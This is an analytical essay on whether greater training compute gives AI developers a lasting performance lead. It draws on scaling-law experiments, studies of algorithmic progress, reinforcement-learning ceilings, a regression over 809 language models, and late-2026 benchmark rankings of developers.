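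They also tested how long models could stay accurate by giving each one a list of words with assigned numbers, then naming one word per turn and asking it to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. Even the best, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was right less than half the time within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn also fell as the models' own earlier errors accumulated in the text they were reading, so the formula's assumption of constant accuracy was wrong for these models. Models that reasoned before answering did not become less accurate in this way.

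A permanent performance gap can still be small. If the error rate per step is proportional to reducible loss, and that loss falls with compute as a power law with the exponent of 0.155 used by Gundlach and colleagues, a developer with 100 times the compute of a rival can complete tasks only about twice as long ($100^{0.155} \approx 2.0$).

Data on task length suggest a larger difference. The research organisation METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the human working time required for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the horizon as a power of effective compute. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. OpenAI's research compute grew at about the same rate, and the paper estimates that algorithms improved by a factor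 of 3.5 a year. These figures imply an exponent of roughly $\ln 3.3/(\ln 3.3 + \ln 3.5)$, or 0.49, so a hundredfold advantage in compute would make the horizon about nine times as long. This estimate is rough, because Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on just two families of models, inferred most of the horizons from other tests, and saw some flattening among the largest models.

Competition can magnify small differences further. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports that an AI player trained with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of their games of Hex, a board game without draws. The result resembles a lottery in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. In that lottery, a hundredfold advantage wins 99% of the time, but other contests may not work like Hex.

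In chess, by contrast, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. More compute still helps against another chess program, but someone who only wants to beat human players doesn't need it. Trading and lawsuits are more like a match between two programs, because even a slight advantage over an opponent can be valuable. In such cases the leader may keep most of the rewards even after the gap in loss has nearly vanished.

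Whether a capability has a limit determines whether export controls cause a delay or a lasting disadvantage. Fogelson and colleagues argue that a country with restricted access to chips will eventually catch up on any capability with a limit, as long as its effective compute keeps growing exponentially. On capabilities without a limit, the country can remain behind for as long as the difference in growth continues.

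### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. An incumbent has 100 units of compute and an entrant has one. Their reducible loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, so the entrant's is $100^{0.05}$, or 1.26, times the incumbent's. A new method can change the amount of useful compute each of them has, the exponent, or both:

| Change | Incumbent's useful compute | Entrant's useful compute | Exponent | Entrant's reducible loss ÷ incumbent's |
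|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.26 |
| Both get a compute multiplier of 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.05 | 1.26 |
| Both gain a fixed 10 units | 110 | 11 | 0.05 | 1.12 |
| Only the entrant gets a multiplier of 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.05 | 1.12 |
| The exponent doubles | 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.58 |
| The incumbent's chips have a conversion factor of 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.12 |
| Conversion factor of 0.1 and doubled exponent | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.26 |

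When both developers get a compute multiplier of 10, each one's reducible loss falls by 11%. If the incumbent's starts at 1.00, it falls to 0.89, and the entrant's falls from 1.26 to 1.12. The ratio stays the same, but the absolute gap shrinks by 11%, from 0.26 to 0.23. Pilz and colleagues' stable ranking and Gundlach and colleagues' shrinking gap are therefore compatible.

A fixed gain helps the entrant more. Ten extra units of compute are a small bonus for the incumbent but take the entrant from one unit to 11. Tucker and colleagues model transfer learning, in which a developer reuses what a model has learned from other data, as a fixed gain. A free base model could have a similar effect on compute, because it saves every developer about the same amount of work.

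Doubling the exponent has the opposite effect. Suppose the new method is as good as the old one at the entrant's scale. The entrant then gains nothing by switching, while the incumbent's reducible loss falls from 1.00 to 0.79. The incumbent would have needed 100 times as much compute to reach 0.79 with the old method. The new method's compute multiplier is therefore 1 for the entrant and 100 for the incumbent, an extreme case of a scale-dependent gain.

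Now suppose there is a ceiling, so that customers notice no further improvement once reducible loss falls below 1.15. At the start, only the incumbent's model is below that level. After a shared multiplier of 10, both models are, and customers have no reason to prefer the incumbent's, even though the ratio is still 1.26. At the rate of shared progress that Gundlach and colleagues assume, which includes cheaper chips, a tenfold gain takes about 20 months.

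### When the old chips lose their value

The conversion factor matters only if the two developers' hardware differs. If the entrant's single unit is made up of the same old chips, a factor of 0.1 applies to both developers and the ratio stays at 1.26. The entrant benefits if it has not yet bought its chips or already owns the kind the new method needs. The factor of 0.1 then applies only to the incumbent, leaving it with ten times the entrant's useful compute. If the new method also has an exponent of 0.10, the ratio returns to 1.26, because the higher exponent offsets the incumbent's loss of 90% of its useful compute.

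These cases fit into one formula. Let $D$ be the incumbent's compute divided by the entrant's, $\kappa$ the conversion factor of the incumbent's chips, and $m$ the compute multiplier that only the entrant has. Then

$$\frac{\text{entrant's reducible loss}}{\text{incumbent's reducible loss}} = \left(\frac{\kappa D}{m}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The incumbent is ahead whenever $\kappa D$ is greater than $m$. As long as more compute helps at all, the exponent affects only the size of the lead, and a ceiling determines whether the lead still matters. To overtake the incumbent, an entrant needs a method that others cannot copy, or one that makes the incumbent's hardware much less useful. If the incumbent has 100 times as much compute, neither a private multiplier of 10 nor a conversion factor of 0.1 is enough alone, but together they would make the two exactly level.

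Even then the incumbent can buy new hardware. Suppose it starts with 100 units, its fleet grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, and all the added chips suit the new method. After a year it has 120 new units, and its 100 old ones are worth ten. If new units cost as much as the old ones did and the supplier can deliver them, the incumbent has more useful compute than before the change, and its old chips provide less than a tenth of it.

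## Experiments on whether new methods pay more at larger scale

Researchers can test whether a new method would widen or narrow an incumbent's lead by fitting a scaling law to both the new method and the old one and comparing the curves. The lead widens if the new method has a higher exponent, and narrows if its performance soon reaches a ceiling.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison. Three of its seven authors also modelled the "meek" developer. The paper tries to explain a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the methods of 2023 needed about 22,000 times less compute than those of 2012 to produce an equally good language model. It examines whether this gain came from many inventions that helped equally at every scale or from a few scale-dependent changes, which would have helped large developers most.

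### Small gains from most inventions

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, tests in which they swapped single components of a transformer for older ones. The transformer had 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers to keep them in a stable range. A newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) gave a gain of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44. Other changes gave less than 1.2.

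Multiplying these figures together overstates their joint effect. When the researchers reverted four components at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the individual results gives 3.55 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T.

The changes tested, including the switch from an older network design to the transformer, together gave a compute multiplier of 7.9 at this scale. Adding other papers' estimates for better data and a few further inventions raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

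### A steeper curve

The older design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer instead compares each word directly with the words before it. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text, and tuned the learning rate for each design. With a floor of 1.9, the fitted curves were

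$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

To match a transformer trained with compute $C$, an LSTM needs $g$ times as much. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$g(C) \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C^{0.39}$$

so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times as large. The multiplier was 7.9 at a loss that the transformer reaches with roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP, and 29 at a stricter threshold. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, it was about 77.

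The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Under the rule *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* proposed in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the developer should instead make the model only 2.8 times larger and use 3.5 times as much data. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived, the new rule saves almost no compute at $10^{20}$ FLOP, but it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and about 130 at $10^{26}$ FLOP. Anyone can apply the new rule for free, but only developers with large training runs save much compute by using it.

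Their reconstruction of the gains at 2023 budgets, which they put at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, looks like this:

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the total, on a log scale | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% | Small training runs, extrapolated |
| New balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% | Calculation from published scaling laws |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% | Small training runs and other papers' estimates |
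| All together | about 3,360 | 100% | |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed total gain, calculated using logarithms because the gains multiply. That total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. For a developer training with $10^{16}$ FLOP, the whole gain might be about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained more from new algorithms than those with small budgets.

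### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia GPU. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho finds the result suggestive but objects to "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. He would like the experiment repeated with larger runs. He also concedes that progress may have been much slower than his own figure of 22,000 implies.

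Small errors in the exponents have a large effect over such a wide range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25%. When they kept the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP as measured, the total gain in 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the curves' other constants fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is much better established than the size of the gain.

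The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. The researchers used a single-layer network because two-layer networks did worse at every size they tried. But few people have studied how best to scale LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning how to scale transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might improve faster with scale. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. A 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do, while a 2022 study of machine translation found little difference between several designs in how quickly they improved with more data.

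Even the changes classed as equally useful at every scale may be more useful at larger scale. The early and modern transformers had exponents of 0.089 and 0.093. If that difference is real, the modern version's advantage would roughly double between $10^{15}$ FLOP and the budgets of 2023.

The transformer is also the method that frontier laboratories adopted. They dropped designs that worked only in small models, so a comparison between the transformer and its predecessor was likely to find a gain that depended on scale. The experiment therefore shows that a change of method can favour large developers by a wide margin, but it is much weaker evidence that the next change will.

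### Later evidence on model design and data

Work from 2026 suggests that Gundlach and colleagues missed part of the scale-dependence. They assumed that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, save a factor of two in compute at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies with higher estimates, a factor of 7 for a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP in one and a factor of 20 for a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP in the other. The studies disagree about the size of the saving, but both find that it grows with compute.

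Better data may have the opposite effect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public data set from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the different combinations, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP per run. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. The newest data had a compute multiplier of 12.0 over the oldest, while the newest recipe had a multiplier of only 3.7 over the oldest. The oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, which mattered most in the LSTM experiments.

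Patel and Han suspect that the data gains shrink in larger models. A small model has limited capacity, so removing poor text helps it a lot, while a large model can absorb almost any text and performs worse if strict filtering leaves too little. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If that is right, the largest gain in the Patel and Han experiment helped small developers most.

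They acknowledge that their runs were too small to settle the question. Many changes to model design save little compute in a small run but prevent a large one from breaking down, for example by keeping the adjustments to its parameters from growing out of control. An experiment at $10^{19}$ FLOP shows almost no benefit from such changes, although a developer with 100,000 GPUs could not do without them.

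### The compute needed to invent a method

A method that helps most at large scale can still come from a small laboratory. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop the methods used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers had adopted. For each one, he added up the compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the hardware.

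The table gives five of his cases, with hardware speed converted into H100s at 1,000 trillion operations a second each.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP used in the experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.08 |
| PTD-P, a way to split training across many GPUs | 2021 | Negligible | 480 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do the transformer's comparisons | 2022 | $6.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 2.5 |
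| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 2022 | $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ | No estimate |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | $3.85 \times 10^{23}$ | No estimate |

The experiments behind the transformer ran on eight GPUs that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. A single H100 running at 30% of its top speed could repeat them in about a day and a half. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer later reduced the compute large developers needed by a factor of several hundred. The transformer could therefore be discovered without large compute holdings, although getting its full benefit required them.

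Chinchilla, by contrast, required training many fairly large models, because the old and new scaling rules give nearly the same results in small runs. Its researchers used about 2,600 times as much compute as the inventors of the transformer did. Gundlach and colleagues expect this difficulty to recur, because a method that improves steeply with compute may look unimpressive, or even worse than the old one, at the scale a small laboratory can afford.

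Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could still have developed under a strict limit on compute. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. The two caps would have ruled out different innovations. Nine of the 36 needed hardly any computation, and most of these were ways to get the same mathematical result with less time or memory. Some of these nine still required hundreds of GPUs, because researchers need a large cluster to test ways of coordinating one.

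Barnett infers that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow the invention of new algorithms in rival countries, because the chips already there are probably enough. But his figures describe past innovations, and the requirements are rising. For innovations that took a significant amount of computation, that amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware grew by a factor of about 2.1. Both rates are close to the 2.2 at which OpenAI's compute was growing, so a laboratory whose holdings stay the same will be able to do less and less of this research. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will require about 1,000 H100s and, where computation matters, $10^{24}$ FLOP. That much computation is still only a tenth to a hundredth of what training a frontier model took in 2025.

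The costs in the catalogue also understate what developers spent, because they leave out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale, and the earlier research on which each paper built. The larger tests can be decisive. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. An entrant may therefore invent ten methods cheaply but have no way to find out which are worth using at large scale.

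Other gaps make it hard to tell whether Barnett overestimated or underestimated the compute that new methods needed. He could not include unpublished methods from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which may have needed far more. But the researchers he studied had little reason to save compute, and with fewer chips they would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones earlier. He also covered only pretraining, so his results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

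### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, the main evidence comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. At regular intervals, they tested it on 1,000 problems held out from training, with 16 attempts at each. Most of their comparisons between training recipes used up to 16,000 GPU-hours per run, and the longest run took 100,000.

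The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the share at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. In the paper's best recipe, $B$ was about 2. A developer that uses $C_{\text{mid}}$ then gets 50% of the possible gain, while one that uses ten times as much gets 99%. Another tenfold increase adds less than one percentage point. An incumbent's extra compute therefore helps a lot in the middle of the curve but adds almost nothing near the top.

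For a given model, the recipe determined the ceiling. Doing the calculations in the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the margin of error of 0.02. A different formula for turning scores into adjustments also raised it substantially. Other choices, such as how to average over the model's answers, mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

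A developer with a poor recipe could not have made up the difference with more chips, but good recipes are easy to copy once published. Khatri and colleagues built theirs entirely from existing techniques, and the Chinese company MiniMax had already identified the problem with numerical precision. The components also overlapped, so removing any one of them from the finished recipe barely changed the performance ceiling and mainly made training less efficient.

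Several of the choices that raised the ceiling helped only in longer runs. Allowing the model to write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but improved its final results. Training on more problems at each step had a similar effect. A small developer comparing these options on a short run would have chosen the wrong ones. In the terms used for pretraining, the options that raised the ceiling have a compute multiplier below 1 in a small run and above 1 in a large one. Beyond the old recipe's ceiling, the multiplier has no finite value, because the old recipe could not reach the same results with any amount of compute.

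A larger model raised the ceiling too. The researchers applied the same recipe to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much compute for reinforcement learning. This comparison leaves out pretraining, so Scout did not necessarily use less compute overall. When more reinforcement learning would do little for one model, a developer can still use the compute to train a better base model with a higher ceiling. An entrant can get the same benefit only if someone gives it a large base model or it can pay to train one.

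The curves predicted longer runs well, but Khatri and colleagues tested them only up to two or three times the compute used to fit them. For the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 50,000. For Scout, they fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the rest of a 45,000-hour run. So a small laboratory could not safely use such curves to predict a run 100 times as large as its own. Most of the evidence also comes from mathematics problems similar to those in training. A joint run on mathematics and programming gave equally regular curves, but they did not test tasks in which a model has to act over many steps.

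Whether present training is anywhere near a ceiling is in dispute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the plateau appears only late, well beyond what most developers with limited compute can spend on reinforcement learning. Over the range it measured, a simpler formula fitted about equally well:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}}\,\log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

where $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of compute and $B_{\text{lin}}$ is the slope. With this formula, every doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points, so a developer with ten times its rival's compute keeps the same lead however much both spend. That cannot continue forever, because no model can get more than 100% of its answers right. Both formulas predicted results reliably up to about twice the compute in the fit, although they did worse on programming and planning than on mathematics. They agree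 over the range that researchers can test and disagree about the much larger budgets at which incumbents would hope to pull ahead.

Epoch AI counts the differences between Khatri and colleagues' recipes as another example of scale-dependent progress. Forethought also thinks reinforcement learning probably helps more at larger scale, partly because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models often solve too few. But it finds no conclusive evidence for this. Reinforcement learning may be valuable mainly for teaching skills that carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and Forethought knows of no accepted way to measure those skills. Developers also apply reinforcement learning last, after making many choices about data and pretraining, so an experiment would have to separate its effect from the effects of those choices at every scale.

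## How well compute explains the ranking of models and developers

Experiments can vary compute while holding everything else constant, but they use far less compute than frontier models. Released models include the largest ones, but their developers differ in data, methods and staff as well as compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate these influences statistically, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. By "secret sauce" they mean whatever lets one company get better results than others from the same compute, such as private data or better engineering.

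### A regression on 809 models

Their measure of performance is MMLU-Pro, which Gundlach and colleagues also used. They relate each model's score to its training compute, its release date and its developer:

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is model $i$'s share of correct answers, adjusted for lucky guesses, and $c_i$ is its training compute. The term $\delta_t$ has one value for each of three release periods, $\nu_j$ has one value for each developer, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the residual. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On this scale, an improvement from 90% to 95% is larger than one from 50% to 55%.

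The fitted slope $\beta_c$ is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{0.79}$, or 2.2. A model that had answered half the questions correctly would then answer 69%. Dividing any other term by the slope gives the equivalent change in compute, in powers of ten. The term for the latest period, late 2024, is 0.69, so developers then needed about $10^{0.69/0.79}$, or 7.5, times less compute than in early 2023 to reach the same score.

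Efficiency differed even more between developers. A typical small developer needed about 61 times as much compute as the most efficient developer, and 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek. The published coefficients imply multipliers of roughly 9 to 13 for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the margins of error are so wide that these companies may have had no advantage. Efficiency also varied between models from the same developer. After allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile.

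In the best-known result, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of frontier models to compute. They split the scores of the best models in the first and last periods into components, and attribute 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88% of that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to compute. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of company 0.3, while GPT-4.5's low efficiency for an OpenAI model subtracted 1.3.

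Those percentages describe only two models, GPT-4.5 and Llama 2 70B. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Differences between companies explain 14% and release dates about 7%, leaving 47% unexplained. Both results can be true because GPT-4.5 had, by the study's count, about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which outweighs a 41-fold difference in efficiency. When two models differ in compute by a factor of two or three, efficiency can easily determine which is better.

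If new methods had helped large training runs most, the regression slope should have risen over time. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the increase was smaller than the standard error. Among the major developers' models, the slope was 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half. Extra compute may therefore have helped less at large scale, though each half contains 61 models, and the compute figures for the largest models are the least reliable.

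### What the count of compute leaves out

Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as six operations per parameter per training token. This covers pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning and inference, so they excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. With those models included, progress at the frontier appeared less dependent on scale, although scale remained the largest factor. The sample ends two months after DeepSeek-R1 appeared, so it covers essentially one paradigm and can't show whether compute's advantage survived the change to the next.

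For mixture-of-experts models, the formula's result also depends on which parameters are counted. Mertens and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at $10^{25.8}$ FLOP, about 19 times the $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ in Epoch AI's data. The formula gives the higher figure with all 671 billion of the model's parameters and the lower one with only the 37 billion used for each token, which probably explains the gap.

This weakens one of the study's main checks. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's size, so Mertens and colleagues took it from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes its own guesses. When they left out every model whose size was guessed this way, compute still contributed most to progress at the frontier. But the best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which had 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B by their count and only four times as much by Epoch AI's. With the original slope, an 80-fold increase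 accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement between those two models, and a fourfold increase for only about a quarter. These shares are rough, because recounting the compute of every mixture-of-experts model would also change the slope. The result for GPT-4.5 is less sensitive to errors in the compute estimate. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, compute still accounts for 2.1 of the 2.5 points with the same slope.

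Training compute can understate how much compute it took to produce a small model. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro had used $10^{23.1}$ FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached that threshold with $10^{21.4}$ FLOP, about one-fiftieth as much. But Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking and distilling a larger model, and the figure leaves out the compute used to train that larger model. Mertens and colleagues include such "teacher" models in their definition of secret sauce, so part of what looks like skill is compute used earlier.

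The 809 models are also less varied than their number suggests. Many are fine-tuned variants, and 770 of the 809 come from just 211 base models. The study assigns each variant the compute of its base model, so any difference in score between variants of the same base model counts as unexplained variation.

### Compute and scores since March 2025

Epoch AI's later data allow a rougher comparison. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Eight points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months later.

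| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 133.1 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 146.5 |
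| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 148.2 |

Compute for the final training run was a poor guide to rank among Grok 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's models. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored one point higher, well within the margin of error. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with about an eighth of the compute. DeepSeek's score rose by 13 points in a year while its training compute grew by only 27%.

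General progress in methods can't explain all of this. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 almost six months later, with about one-eleventh of the compute. At the fourfold yearly improvement that Amodei assumed, six months of progress would only halve the compute needed. The rest of the difference could come from Moonshot's own methods, from distillation, or from errors in the estimate of GPT-5's compute. Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable Moonshot's and DeepSeek's models are, since Epoch AI notes that models with downloadable parameters tend to do worse on private tests.

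### Holdings and results in late 2026

A developer's total compute, which includes compute for experiments, might predict its ranking better than the compute used in a single training run. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. The company replaced several tests when it launched version 5 in October 2026, so the table uses only scores from that version. The table also includes a ranking from Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that ranking.

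The newest scores come from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The compute figures are Epoch AI's median estimates in H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 | Best score on version 5 | Source and date of score | Best place on Arena, 16–22 November 2026 |
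|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 62 | Artificial Analysis, 17 November | Outside the top 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 60 | Artificial Analysis, 17 November | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 65 | PYMNTS, November | 5 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 50 | Tom's Hardware, November | 4 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | – | – | Outside the top 10 |
| Moonshot | No estimate | 46 | Artificial Analysis, 27 October | 22 |
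| DeepSeek | No estimate | 32 | Artificial Analysis, 27 October | Outside the top 20 |

The three developers with the most compute have the three highest scores on version 5, but not in the same order. Among the four American developers with a score, the rankings by compute and by score agree only loosely, and nine of the 24 possible orders would match at least as well. Google leads on Arena, while OpenAI, which has the largest estimated compute holdings, has no model in the top ten.

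The regression helps explain why compute only loosely predicts the ranking. If OpenAI's training runs exceeded Anthropic's by the same factor of 1.5 as its total compute, a score of 50% would rise to 53% under the slope of 0.79. A 41-fold spread in efficiency between one company's own models can easily outweigh that gain. Differences in compute this small are therefore unlikely to determine the ranking, even if compute is the most important cause of progress.

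The ranking also changes within weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led when version 5 appeared on 27 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then overtook it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Carbon before the end of November. The scores for Opus 5.5 and Carbon each moved by a point between reports, so a one-point lead means little.

A model's score also depends on how long it reasons. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that the leading models tie at 62 if Fable 5.2 runs one setting below its maximum, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. Part of Anthropic's lead in the table therefore comes from compute that the tester paid for.

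### Large holdings without the lead

Meta has had as much compute as a frontier developer but no leading model. Its Llama 4 models of 2025 fell short of the frontier, and in April 2026 it started a new line with Muse Spark. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 157.7 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro from a month earlier. Meta has since reached fourth place on Arena, but its best score on version 5 is 15 points behind Anthropic's. Its holdings may also be smaller than the table suggests, because Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 0.6 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

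A developer's largest site is a poor measure of its total compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, but SpaceXAI was probably fifth in total compute. OpenAI says it already had 1.9 gigawatts across all its sites at the end of 2025, twice the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI also reports that SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so part of it is used for rivals' models.

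Ownership of compute explains the ranking even less well. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Of these five, only Google has a model within ten points of the top on version 5.

### How far behind the smaller developers are

Even rough figures on Chinese developers' holdings are scarce. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American companies, but Epoch AI believes the five in the table have more compute than any other developers. Moonshot, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi therefore probably have less than SpaceXAI. The press reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips in January 2025 would put its holdings at about an eighth of the 386,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had a few weeks earlier. That gap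 is wider than the factor of two or three that Amodei guessed.

With these resources they have come fairly close on some measures. Moonshot's Kimi K3 trails Gemini 4 Carbon by 39 points on Arena, so users would prefer Kimi K3 in about 44% of direct comparisons. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model on one of the nine tests in version 5, which consists of command-line programming tasks. Xiaomi's best entry in Arena's web-page programming ranking was 30th, and users would prefer it to the leader in about a quarter of comparisons.

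Most estimates of how far Chinese models lag American ones compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models. These groups do not match the two countries exactly, since OpenAI and Google also release some open models and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. But the leading open models are now Chinese, so the lag between open and closed models is a reasonable guide to how far Chinese developers trail American ones.

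Epoch AI calculated how far open models lagged behind the best models of any kind for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the latest date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or eight points on its index, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. The lag was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with. Epoch AI thinks both figures may be too low, because of the private tests and because the leading companies do not always release their best models.

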